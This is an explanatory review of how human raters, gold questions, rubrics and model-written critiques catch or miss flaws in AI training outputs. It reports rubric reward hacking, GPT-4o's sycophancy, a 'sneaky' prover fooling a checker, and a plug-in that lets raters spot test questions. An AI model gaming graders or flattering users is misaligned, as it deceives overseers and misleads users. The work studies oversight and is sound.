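The researchers found the most errors in the authoritative outputs, while the workers found the fewest there. The workers weren't obviously careless. When the researchers slipped in a response to a different prompt, workers rated it below the genuine one more than 97% of the time. But anyone who reads both texts will notice a response on the wrong subject, whereas catching a false date in a fluent paragraph requires a search. Workers were instructed to search, but the pay rates imply that they typically spent less than three minutes checking a pair of outputs for seven kinds of error.

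Hosking and colleagues call their own marks "expert", but they are language researchers with no special training in drinks or household products. They probably had more reason than the other raters to look things up, so the gap in the table reflects effort at least as much as expertise. Because the study treated their marks as correct, it can't show how many errors the authoritative tone made them miss too.

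*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared how trained experts and crowd workers scored replies to people describing their troubles. In the conversations the researchers examined closely, some crowd workers read a reply as dismissive while others read the same reply as validating, but no two experts disagreed in that way. Agreement doesn't prove that ratings are accurate, but it makes them less noisy.

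### Evidence that misleads professionals

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested score for how suspicious it looked. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were right, inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were about equally accurate, at 79.7% and 82.3%. When the suggestions were wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for the inexperienced radiologists and 45.5% for the very experienced ones.

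Experience thus added less than three points on the easy cases and about 26 on the misleading ones. A developer who compared raters only on ordinary outputs could easily conclude that experience isn't worth paying for. Even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The test was artificial, and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate for a product doctors would use.

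Citations can also mislead experts. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. Then they saw an AI system's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

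In 48 cases, however, the physician was right at first and the system was wrong. Physicians who saw no support in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one citation supported the wrong answer kept their own in only 8 of 23. The counts are small, and the physicians decided which citations were supportive, so those already doubting their answer may have been more likely to see support. Real lines from a passage that seemed to support a wrong answer also misled the readers in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

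Experts don't always check sources. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten domain experts evaluated a system that answers questions about scholarly papers. They were strict about numbers and technical detail, but only one checked the citations without being asked.

### Signs that training can remove

The clearest case of experts losing an advantage comes from fiction. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared excerpts by professional-level writers with AI imitations of 50 famous authors. The judges were 28 people from graduate writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers.

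When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing, while general readers preferred the quality of the AI writing. The trained readers also agreed with each other much more. Their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for the general readers, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The researchers then trained ChatGPT on each author's complete works. After that, experts also preferred the AI's prose, choosing it for quality an estimated 58% of the time, compared with 70% for general readers. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports the same change as a drop in the gap between expert and lay judgments, from 38.7 points to 6.7. It suggests that the extra training removed the clichés and awkward phrases that had helped experts recognize AI text.

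Literary quality has no answer key, so the trained readers may just have preferred better prose. Nobody had trained the model on their judgments, either. Expert raters who seem hard to fool may be recognizing the habits of one generation of models. If they reject answers with those habits, training will remove the habits, whether or not the answers improve in ways that are harder to see.

### How laboratories choose and train raters

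OpenAI's early work set a pattern of close supervision. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave raters detailed instructions, answered their questions in a shared chat room and regularly told them how they were doing. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

For their 2022 model, Ouyang and colleagues chose raters partly by how closely they matched the researchers in flagging sensitive content and ranking answers. Raters in a second group, hired without a screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened group, and the two groups preferred much the same answers. Screening raters this way selects people who judge as the researchers do, so it may also select people who miss the same errors. It doesn't test subject knowledge,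 such as pharmacology.

Raters who pass a qualification test can still do poor work. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) checked 108 error annotations by crowd workers who had passed a qualification task and judged only 45.3% correct, about the same share as for language models.

Companies have since paid much more for subject knowledge. Mercor, which recruits experts such as physicians, lawyers and scientists, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. Bloomberg reported that month that OpenAI was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models. The data workers in the union's survey earned a median of $15 an hour.

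The expert work is often part-time. Mercor's later figure of $4 million a day for 30,000 contractors comes to about $133 each per day, or roughly an hour and a half of work if the average rate hadn't changed. Individual contractors vary widely around these averages. Companies will pay high rates for knowledge, but those rates don't measure how many more errors it helps them catch.

### From rating answers to writing rubrics

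At specialists' rates, it is wasteful to have one read every answer a model produces in training when she could write a rubric for an AI grader instead. Suppose a physician earning $150 an hour spends two hours writing a rubric for one medical question. The rubric costs $300, or $3 per answer if the grader uses it to score 100 answers. Having the physician read each answer for ten minutes would cost $25 per answer. The rubric also records her knowledge in a form other specialists can inspect and correct, and the grader applies it without tiring.

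When a physician writes a rubric for a grader to follow, she no longer sees the answers herself. The grader deducts points only for the mistakes she listed in advance, even though she could have caught others by reading the answers.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied both this problem and the separate problem of careless graders. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader, and had three leading AI models recheck the results. Every 25 training steps, they took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and counted how many all three models rejected.

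With the weak grader, that share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21% on medical questions and between 19% and 28% on science. Both graders made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions, though the weak one made about seven times as many. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, only implied the required content, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. For example, if a criterion asks for a drug's dose and the maximum number of days, an answer that gives only the dose might pass.

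A better grader didn't fix the mismatch between the rubric and overall quality. On the medical questions with the strong grader, the three models judging the answers preferred the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without it. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much longer.

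Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this to how the rubrics were weighted. About 90% of the weight went to things an answer should contain, and under 9% to things it should avoid, such as false statements. A model can therefore raise its score by adding relevant-sounding claims, and it loses little if some are wrong. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't retrain the model with a rebalanced rubric.

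Experts might write better rubrics than the automatically generated ones in this study. Physicians wrote the criteria for HealthBench, a medical test, and the imbalance there was smaller but still large, with 76% of the weight on what an answer should contain. The judges in the study were all AI models, which may share blind spots, so nobody yet knows whether physicians would also have preferred the untrained model.

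Other 2026 experiments test remedies. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes the score harder to exploit by removing a random part of the criteria from the reward at each training step, and found that removing 30 to 50% worked best. This can't supply a criterion that nobody wrote. *RubricArmor* (2026) addresses that gap, starting from cases in which poor answers earned full reward because an AI-written rubric left out something essential. More directly, a legal benchmark run by Artificial Analysis gives no credit to work that contains a serious invented claim, even if it meets every criterion. The grader must be able to recognize the invention, for instance by comparing the work with its source documents.

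### GPT-4o and the testers who thought something was off

Expert testers' impressions of an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, conflicted with ordinary users' ratings. OpenAI went with the users and released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI called this behavior sycophancy, and its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update got past the company's checks.

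OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users tend to favor agreeable responses, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the company published no figures for the effect of any single change.

Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI's experienced testers also tried each new model, in sessions the company informally calls "vibe checks", and some reported that this one "felt" slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test that measured sycophancy. Faced with favorable numbers and a few vague objections, it released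 the update.

By Sunday, April 27, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the old version. The restoration took about a day. The company described the release as "the wrong call".

The testers did somewhat better than the users. They sensed a flaw but couldn't put it into words, and an objection that nobody can check is easily outweighed by quantitative results. The comparison isn't entirely even, because users judged replies to their own messages, where agreement is pleasant, while the testers judged the model's behavior in general. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers there were or how many objected, so we can't tell from this episode how reliable such impressions are.

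OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and user tests look good. This rule will sometimes delay a harmless update. Its value depends on how often experts' unexplained doubts turn out to be right, which OpenAI would have to track over many releases.

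## What do test questions with known answers catch, and what do they miss?

Employers usually check raters by mixing in test questions with known answers (gold questions), measuring how often raters agree, giving more weight to raters who seem reliable, and holding calibration sessions, in which raters compare their judgments of the same examples. These checks are good at catching careless raters and those who miss familiar flaws. They reveal almost nothing about flaws that nobody has noticed yet, which are the kind that training on ratings tends to select.

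### What a gold question measures

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, say that test questions with known answers, called gold questions, should have objective, unambiguous answers and look like ordinary tasks, and that no worker should see the same one often. The set also has to be small, because experts write the answers and the employer pays raters for work that produces no new data. On Figure Eight, the crowdsourcing platform they studied, workers by default took an entry quiz of ten gold questions and then got one more on each page of ten tasks. To stay trusted, they had to get 70% of their gold questions right.

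Suppose a rater misses 30% of known flaws and gets ten gold questions, each containing one. The chance that she fails at least one is

1 − 0.7^10 = 97%

On a test of ten questions, a careful rater who misses only 5% of questions on average will still miss at least one 40% of the time, so an employer who dismissed everyone with a single miss would lose many good raters. With a pass mark of 70%, nearly all the careful raters pass, but so do 65% of the raters who miss 30% on average. Separating the two groups takes more questions. With 100 questions and a pass mark of 80%, only about 2% of the weaker raters pass. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of gold questions (those with known answers) should equal the square root of the number of judgments a worker makes. By that rule, a rater would reach 100 gold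 questions only after 10,000 judgments.

Gold questions are harder to write for chatbot answers than for pictures, because two honest raters may prefer different answers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) model a rater who sometimes pays attention, voting as an attentive person would, and otherwise picks at random. If every attentive person prefers answer A, a rater who pays attention 60% of the time picks A 80% of the time, against 100% for a fully attentive rater. If only 55% of attentive people prefer A, she picks it 53% of the time, against 55%. That gap is a tenth as large, so detecting it takes at least a hundred times as many questions. Gold questions therefore need nearly certain answers.

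Liu and colleagues also show that raters who know about the test adjust their effort to it. In ordinary statistics, the chance of misjudging a rater falls exponentially as the sample grows. When a rater earns a bonus for passing and chooses her effort accordingly, that chance falls only about as fast as 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of gold questions. Going from 10 questions to 40 cuts it by roughly 60%. In experiments on the survey site Prolific, their gold questions still revealed raters' behavior better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to do something specific.

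In the model, bad ratings come from a lack of effort. A fully attentive rater is right by definition, so the model cannot represent a flaw that attentive people miss.

### Agreement and weighted votes

Without an answer key, employers can compare raters with each other. Raw agreement is misleading, since two raters who each approve 90% of outputs at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

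κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The two random raters have a kappa of 0, and perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed 72.6% of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement was 50%, as it would be for an even choice between two answers.

Agreement can also show whose votes to trust. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on patient records, where several observers may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. Their method can start from a majority vote and then alternate two steps:

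1. Treat the current best guesses as the truth and estimate each observer's error rates from them.
2. Recalculate the probability of each possible answer, giving more weight to observers with low error rates.

The steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. Suppose the method estimates that one rater is right 95% of the time and two others 60% of the time. If the first rater calls an output flawed and the others call it sound, her vote gives odds of 19 to 1 for "flawed" and their votes together give odds of 2.25 to 1 for "sound". If flawed and sound outputs are equally common, the probability that this one is flawed is 89%. Her vote outweighs the other two, but the method based its 95% estimate on how often she agreed with the consensus on other outputs.

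### Calibration sessions

In a calibration session, raters judge the same examples, compare verdicts and settle how the instructions apply to borderline cases. This removes disagreements that come from vague guidelines. It can also spread a mistake if the most confident rater is wrong and persuades the others.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a procedure that guards against this. The company was auditing SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of 731 programming tasks with automated tests. It trained experienced engineers on the goals, the types of fault and the edge cases, then assigned five to each suspect task. Each engineer judged the task before seeing an AI pipeline's conclusions, and they escalated disagreements instead of settling them by vote. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, while the AI-assisted review found 200. They named tests that let incomplete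 work pass as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the AI-assisted review.

### When every rater misses the same flaw

Suppose raters reject 90% of outputs that contain a familiar flaw and wrongly reject 5% of correct ones. Half the gold questions (test questions with known answers) are correct outputs and half contain familiar flaws. Of 100 model outputs, 50 are correct and 50 have familiar flaws. After training, 30 of the flawed outputs have a new kind of flaw instead, which raters can't tell from correct work.

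| Measure | Before the new flaw | After |
|---|---|---|
| Score on gold questions | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Agreement between two raters | 86% | 89% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| False approval rate | 10% | 61% |

The false approval rate rises sixfold while the gold score stays the same and raw agreement goes up. Kappa falls slightly, but only because raters now approve more outputs, which raises chance agreement. The gold score, raw agreement and kappa would all be the same if the 30 outputs had actually become correct, so more checks of this kind can't show whether the outputs are correct or raters are wrongly approving them.

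Weighting raters by reliability can make things worse. If a specialist who judges all 100 outputs correctly joins raters who approve the 30 outputs with the new flaw, the Dawid–Skene procedure still labels those 30 outputs sound. It then calculates that she wrongly rejected 30 of 80 sound outputs, or 38%, compared with 5% for everyone else, and gives her votes less weight.

*Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) offers a method that works even when most workers are unreliable and collude. The employer judges a few items personally, and the method uses those judgments to identify the reliable workers. That would help the specialist only if the employer notices the new flaw. The method also assumes that reliable workers make errors independently, which they don't when they share a blind spot.

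Gold sets lag behind the model because someone has to notice a flaw, and be sure that it is one, before it can go into a gold question. Requiring objective, highly certain answers also keeps out flaws that experts still argue about. Liu and colleagues used a reward model to help choose their questions. If this were done in training and the reward model had already learned to score a hidden flaw highly, the gold set could penalize raters who object to that flaw.

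### Raters who recognize the test

Because a gold set is small, its questions repeat often. Checco and colleagues consider a job with 2,000 ordinary tasks, each done by three workers, and 100 gold questions. If every worker takes the entry quiz and does one page, the job needs about 667 workers. Each gold question then appears about 73 times, compared with three for each ordinary task.

They designed a browser plug-in to exploit this. It turns each question into a short fingerprint and sends it to a shared server, which counts the fingerprints and warns workers about questions that come up too often. Workers share only which questions to be careful with, not the answers. Slightly rewriting gold questions doesn't defeat the plug-in, since similar questions get similar fingerprints.

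The researchers simulated the attack on the logs of two real jobs. In some versions of the first job, workers could finish in a fifth of the time by answering only the flagged questions, about two per page, and stay above the 70% pass mark. In the second, with 76,183 judgments, workers saved about half their time and lost 4% in accuracy. The researchers assumed that every worker used the plug-in. If only a tenth did, the time saved would be negligible.

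Real workers behaved better than the simulated ones. In a live test, 244 people sorted clothing reviews by whether they mentioned a problem with size or fit, and some had a plug-in that marked the gold questions. Those with the plug-in spent longer on the gold questions but didn't neglect the rest. After the first three pages, they got 92.3% of the other questions right, compared with 63.6% for people without the plug-in. The researchers think knowing which questions were tests may have lowered their stress. But the workers knew the employer had supplied the plug-in, and they might be less diligent with one they used secretly.

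Over the whole task, the group without the plug-in got 81.9% of the gold questions right but only 65.9% of the ordinary ones, although workers in a pilot had found the gold questions harder. The experiment was small, so some of that gap may be chance, but an employer who relied on the gold score would have overestimated these workers' accuracy by 16 points.

Countermeasures cost money or hurt honest workers. The researchers estimate that raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the job. Flagging people who answer ordinary questions too quickly would also catch honest workers who are just fast. Keeping the same workers for longer is more promising, because fewer people see the gold questions and workers tend to improve with practice.

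### When the answer key is wrong

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems with answers that a program can check. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), which announced the set, reported that second reviews of a random sample had found errors in about one problem in 20. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* said that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The corrected set came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that 42% of the problems had contained errors. The changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed, out of 350.

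The later figure is about eight times the first estimate. The two aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had added problems since 2024 and the later review may have counted more kinds of error. But the first estimate also depended on how many errors a second reviewer would notice, and second reviewers may have missed the same errors as the original reviewers.

SWE-bench Verified, an older set of 500 programming problems, went through a similar filter in 2024, when three expert engineers independently reviewed each candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one, and another team rechecked whatever they flagged. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%). In one, the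 tests called a function by a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed.

The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found hard. Faulty problems should be common among those, since a fault can make a good model fail. At least 16% of the whole set is faulty (82 problems). The audit didn't cover the 362 problems that the model solved consistently, so it would have missed any tests there that were too lenient.

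Answer keys for gold questions probably contain fewer errors than those for research mathematics, because employers choose gold questions to be clear. But even a few wrong keys do damage. If a key marks a subtly flawed output as correct, raters lose a point for catching the flaw. Figure Eight showed workers the key's answer after each miss, so a wrong key would also teach them to approve the flaw. If keys were wrong as often as FrontierMath's, a perfect rater would score 58% and fail the 70% mark.

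An employer can look for wrong answer keys by rechecking the questions that its best raters fail, much as OpenAI did with o3. This check misses a wrong key when the raters make the same mistake as the person who wrote it, because they then pass the question.

### Planting fresh flaws

One way to keep a gold set current is to damage outputs on purpose. For example, Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71, the worst caught 30, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Human readers also have trouble with missing premises.

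Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system that objected to everything could have scored well. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) includes a clean copy of each paper to measure them, alongside three damaged ones. The damaged copies contain errors in mathematics, numbers, citations and general content, each at a subtle, clear or blatant level. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers planted 90 mistakes in copies of papers they had helped write, so they were less likely to misjudge what counted as an error.

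These studies tested AI reviewers, so we can't assume people would detect flaws at the same rates. Tests with planted flaws have the same limits for both, though. They can only include flaws that someone thought of. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers also checked that reviewers could detect each error, which makes the test fair but excludes the errors that reviewers can't detect.

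The mismatch between planted and real flaws matters when an employer uses the planted ones to estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose raters catch 70% of planted flaws and also find 14 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to catch as planted ones, there are 20 real flaws and raters missed six. If training has favored flaws that are hard to catch, and raters catch only 10% of real flaws, there are 140 and raters missed 126.

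Planted flaws would come closer to selected ones if a model learned to write them by fooling a checker, as Kirchner and colleagues' "sneaky" prover did, though only on tasks with known answers. Planting flaws often has a side benefit, since raters who see them regularly may be less prone to the lapses that set in when targets are rare. (OpenAI has also used planted bugs to train critique models.)

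### Slow panels and real-world failures

A developer can instead send a sample of ordinary rated outputs to experts who have as much time as they need. The sample has to be random, because a sample of only the outputs that raters disagreed about would leave out the ones that fooled everyone.

The cost of finding a flaw with an expert panel depends on how common the flaw is. If a new exploit appears in 1% of outputs, a developer needs to sample about 300 outputs for a 95% chance of including at least one example. If panels recognize the flaw only 30% of the time, a 95% chance of catching it requires about 1,000 outputs. If five experts each spend 50 minutes on every output, the median time in McAleese and colleagues' study, and earn $85 an hour, reviewing 1,000 outputs costs about $350,000. Once training has spread the exploit to 30% of outputs, reviewing around 32 is enough and costs about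 $11,000, but by then the exploit has already shaped the model.

A panel that doesn't recognize a flaw will miss it in every sample it checks. Experts reviewed both FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified before release, but only later reviews, with more people or with AI help, found many of the faults.

Real use can expose flaws that no reviewer thought of. A developer can trace a reported failure back to similar outputs that raters approved and turn one of them into a gold question. This can work quickly when a flaw is visible in ordinary conversation and many people use the model, as with GPT-4o's flattery. But a wrong figure in a financial memo may cause a loss years later, and the client may never connect it to the memo. No laboratory appears to publish how often it traces such failures back to its raters, so it isn't known how many gold questions are created this way.

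## How much do model-written critiques help raters find flaws?

People find more flaws in short summaries and short programs when a model lists possible ones for them. There is less evidence that critiques stop raters from approving wrong answers, which is what training on ratings needs. When OpenAI researchers measured this directly on hard programming problems, critiques made no significant difference. Critique models have improved a great deal since then, but the newer experiments mostly measure how much they help programmers, coding agents or AI judges.

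### Summaries with a planted flaw

Saunders and colleagues asked paid workers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and the texts were roughly 1,500 to 2,900 words long. For half the assignments, the worker also saw up to eight model-written critiques, with those the model rated most helpful at the top. Workers could copy a critique into their own list with one click.

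Some summaries came from the model, some from people doing the task honestly, and some from people who deliberately included a flaw that was hard to spot. The people who included a flaw recorded it and later checked whether the other workers had found it.

| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading summaries: worker found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of workers' critiques that the writer judged valid | 73% | 71% |
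| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Model-written summaries: worker found at least one fault | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written summaries: average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |

Each percentage for the planted flaw has a standard error of about five points, so the true gain is probably between 4 and 32 points.

Workers had no time limit, and the instructions told them to take long enough to find every flaw in at least 90% of summaries. Without critiques, they still missed the planted flaw almost 75% of the time. The instructions also told them to read only as much of the text as they needed, which may explain some of the misses. Workers with critiques took slightly longer because they wrote more, and they missed the planted flaw 55% of the time.

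Workers with help wrote more critiques, and the share that were valid barely changed, so they also wrote more invalid ones. The table's figures imply about 0.39 invalid critiques per summary with help and 0.23 without. In training, each invalid critique could lower the reward for something that wasn't wrong.

The model-written summaries had no known flaws to check against. Most of the extra critiques of these summaries concerned minor points, although workers also found more that were major or critical. Saunders and colleagues concede that they often can't tell a good critique of a poor summary from a misleading critique of a good one.

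The critic learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of workers, so it was unlikely to raise a point that none of them would have raised. Such a critic can help a rater notice flaws they missed by reading too quickly, but it probably helps less with flaws that nobody in the pool knows how to recognize.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues trained a critic for code, based on GPT-4, which they called CriticGPT. Their method had four steps:

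1. Contractors edited code that ChatGPT had written, adding subtle bugs, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. They also ran an existing critic on the damaged code. The researchers asked them to use only bugs that the critic missed in at least one of three attempts, though they didn't strictly enforce this.
2. The same contractor then ranked four critiques of the damaged code. Models had written three of them, and the fourth consisted of the contractor's own bug descriptions. For each critique, she also rated whether it mentioned the planted bug, whether it missed anything serious, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems.
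3. The researchers fitted a reward model to the contractors' overall rankings and trained the critic against it, as in ordinary RLHF.
4. When the finished critic reviewed a program, a search procedure generated many candidate critiques and picked one.

Critiques of ordinary answers are hard to rank because a contractor who can't see a bug in a program also can't tell that a critique has missed it, and she may have no way to check an obscure claim. If she planted the bug herself, she knows at least one thing that a good critique should mention. Contractors agreed with each other much more often when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained only on code without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

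The critic learns from the kinds of bugs contractors think to plant. McAleese and colleagues found that training made it leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Gold sets built from planted flaws have the same weakness. A critic trained this way could therefore miss the same unfamiliar flaws as the raters it helps.

### Longer critiques catch more and invent more

CriticGPT's critiques consist of passages copied from the program, each followed by a comment. A critique that comments on more passages is more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include a false alarm, meaning an invented or trivial problem.

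The search procedure lets the researchers choose where to settle between the two. They force the critic to start by quoting a passage and sample four continuations. They keep the two that the reward model scores highest, extend each in four new ways, and repeat until they have 28 candidates. They then pick the candidate with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages commented on

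where λ is a bonus for each passage. The table uses invented scores to show how the choice of λ changes the winner.

| Candidate | Passages | Reward score | Total at λ = 0 | Total at λ = 0.25 | Total at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1.4 | **1.4** | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| B | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **2.0** | 3.0 |
| C | 7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.85 | **3.6** |

Most of the published results use a setting that produced about four comments per critique. McAleese and colleagues don't know which setting would be best for training, because finding out would have required collecting ratings and training a model separately for each one, which they considered too expensive.

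The best setting probably depends on how much time raters have. Suppose a program has one bug, which a list of eight comments includes 80% of the time and a list of four includes 60% of the time. All the other comments are false alarms. A rater who checks every comment is more likely to find the bug with the long list. But a rater with time to check only three comments, picked at random, finds it 30% of the time with the long list and 45% with the short one. Putting the most promising comments first, as Saunders and colleagues did, would help with both lists if the critic can tell which those are.

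### What people added to the critic's work

The contractors in the CriticGPT experiments reported a median of five years' experience with Python, and they could run the code and look things up. The critic models still caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. Ordinary ChatGPT also beat the contractors when simply asked for a critique, so that result didn't require specialized training. McAleese and colleagues believe that some people could outperform the critics, but they compared the models with a representative sample of the experienced contractors who work on ChatGPT.

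They also tested the critics on natural errors, meaning mistakes ChatGPT made in real use. Contractors who didn't know who wrote each critique preferred CriticGPT's to a human's in 63% of comparisons. On planted bugs, they preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. The researchers could include only natural errors that an earlier rater had already noticed, so these errors were easier to catch, and the test contains no flaw that every rater missed.

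In another condition, contractors received CriticGPT's critique and could edit it. They often deleted comments and less often added them. The edited critiques were more thorough than those contractors wrote alone, but no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contained fewer false alarms than CriticGPT's critiques, but more than the contractors' unaided ones. So if a critic misses a hidden flaw, a contractor editing its critique will probably miss it too.

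OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), reports that people with CriticGPT outperform people without it 60% of the time. This again measures preference between critiques, as the figure is roughly how often a second contractor preferred the assisted one. It is a modest lead over 50% and doesn't show how many more wrong programs an assisted rater would reject.

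### Answers that a rater had called flawless

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on a large part of ChatGPT's training data, mostly non-code tasks, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. Second raters who saw no critique gave "flawless" answers similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

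These percentages have different denominators. The 24% applies only to answers in which the critic reported a problem, while the 6% applies to answers rated flawless, whether or not a critic had flagged them. If the critic flagged half the answers, reviewers would have marked down 12% of all answers, twice the rate of an ordinary second rating. If it flagged a quarter, they would have marked down 6%, the same as a second rating. The critic would still have saved work, because reviewers would have found the same number of bad answers by reading only a quarter as many answers.

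Reviewers could see the critique, so some may have marked an answer down only because the critic objected to it. The 24% also excludes flaws that the critic didn't report. The result still shows that a second review can overturn many confident approvals in real training data, including on subjects for which the critic had little special training.

### Choosing the correct program

In an appendix, McAleese and colleagues describe their most direct test of whether critiques help raters judge correctness. They used hard competition-style programming problems, where automated tests show which solutions work. GPT-4 rarely solved these, so the researchers sampled many attempts and paired one that passed the tests with one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the correct program and couldn't run the code. Some also saw one model-written critique of each program.

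Contractors with critiques did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers call their results "broadly negative". Contractors were also less accurate on harder problems, where they most need help.

The researchers suspect unequal effort was the cause. They had generated a great many attempts to find each pair, while the critic got only one try at each program and couldn't spot the resulting bugs. They did not test whether more computing power would have helped. The critic was also an early version that did not use the search procedure, so a stronger one might do better.

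The same inequality would arise in training, where a critic gets a single pass against a huge number of sampled outputs. But the failed programs in this experiment only had to get past the researchers' pairing process and a contractor, so training could produce programs that are harder to judge.

Part of the difficulty may be that critics are weakest on the cases where raters most need help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a model was more accurate than human raters when its confidence was high, but less accurate when its confidence was low. If a developer let the model decide the high-confidence cases and sent the low-confidence ones to people, a critic built from the same model might give those raters little help.

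### From short answers to whole repositories

The answers in CriticGPT's training data averaged fewer than 400 tokens. In 2024 OpenAI said it was beginning to build similar critics into the system its raters use. In December 2025, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues described CriticGPT in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. They were writing about code review for programmers, so their remark doesn't show whether OpenAI's raters ever received such a critic.

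Their replacement is part of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Earlier reviewers typically saw only the lines a programmer wanted to change, but this one can read the whole repository (all of a project's code) and run programs. In tests with GPT-5, these abilities led it to catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. Further training specifically for code review improved it again.

OpenAI tuned the reviewer to accept missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that is often wrong. Trębacz and colleagues say that a comment is worth making if this quantity is positive:

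P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(wrong) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug takes an hour to fix later, checking a comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm does further harm equivalent to five lost minutes. A comment with a 50% chance of being right is worth 30 − 10 − 2.5 = 17.5 minutes on average. At a 20% chance, it is worth 12 − 10 − 4 = −2 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. A critic that follows this rule will leave out many comments that are each unlikely to be right, including some that are correct.

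When OpenAI trains models to write code, it prefers the opposite balance, with automated checks that catch as many mistakes as possible, since no person has to read the false alarms. An assisted rater's verdicts also go into training, where a missed flaw is harmful, but she has to check every comment herself.

By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, and over 80% of reactions to its comments were positive. Programmers changed their code in response to 53% of its comments on human-written changes and 46% of those on changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues consider it about equally effective on both. These figures show that programmers find many comments useful, but not how many bugs the reviewer misses. OpenAI also reports that fewer approved changes later needed a bug fix, but gives no number.

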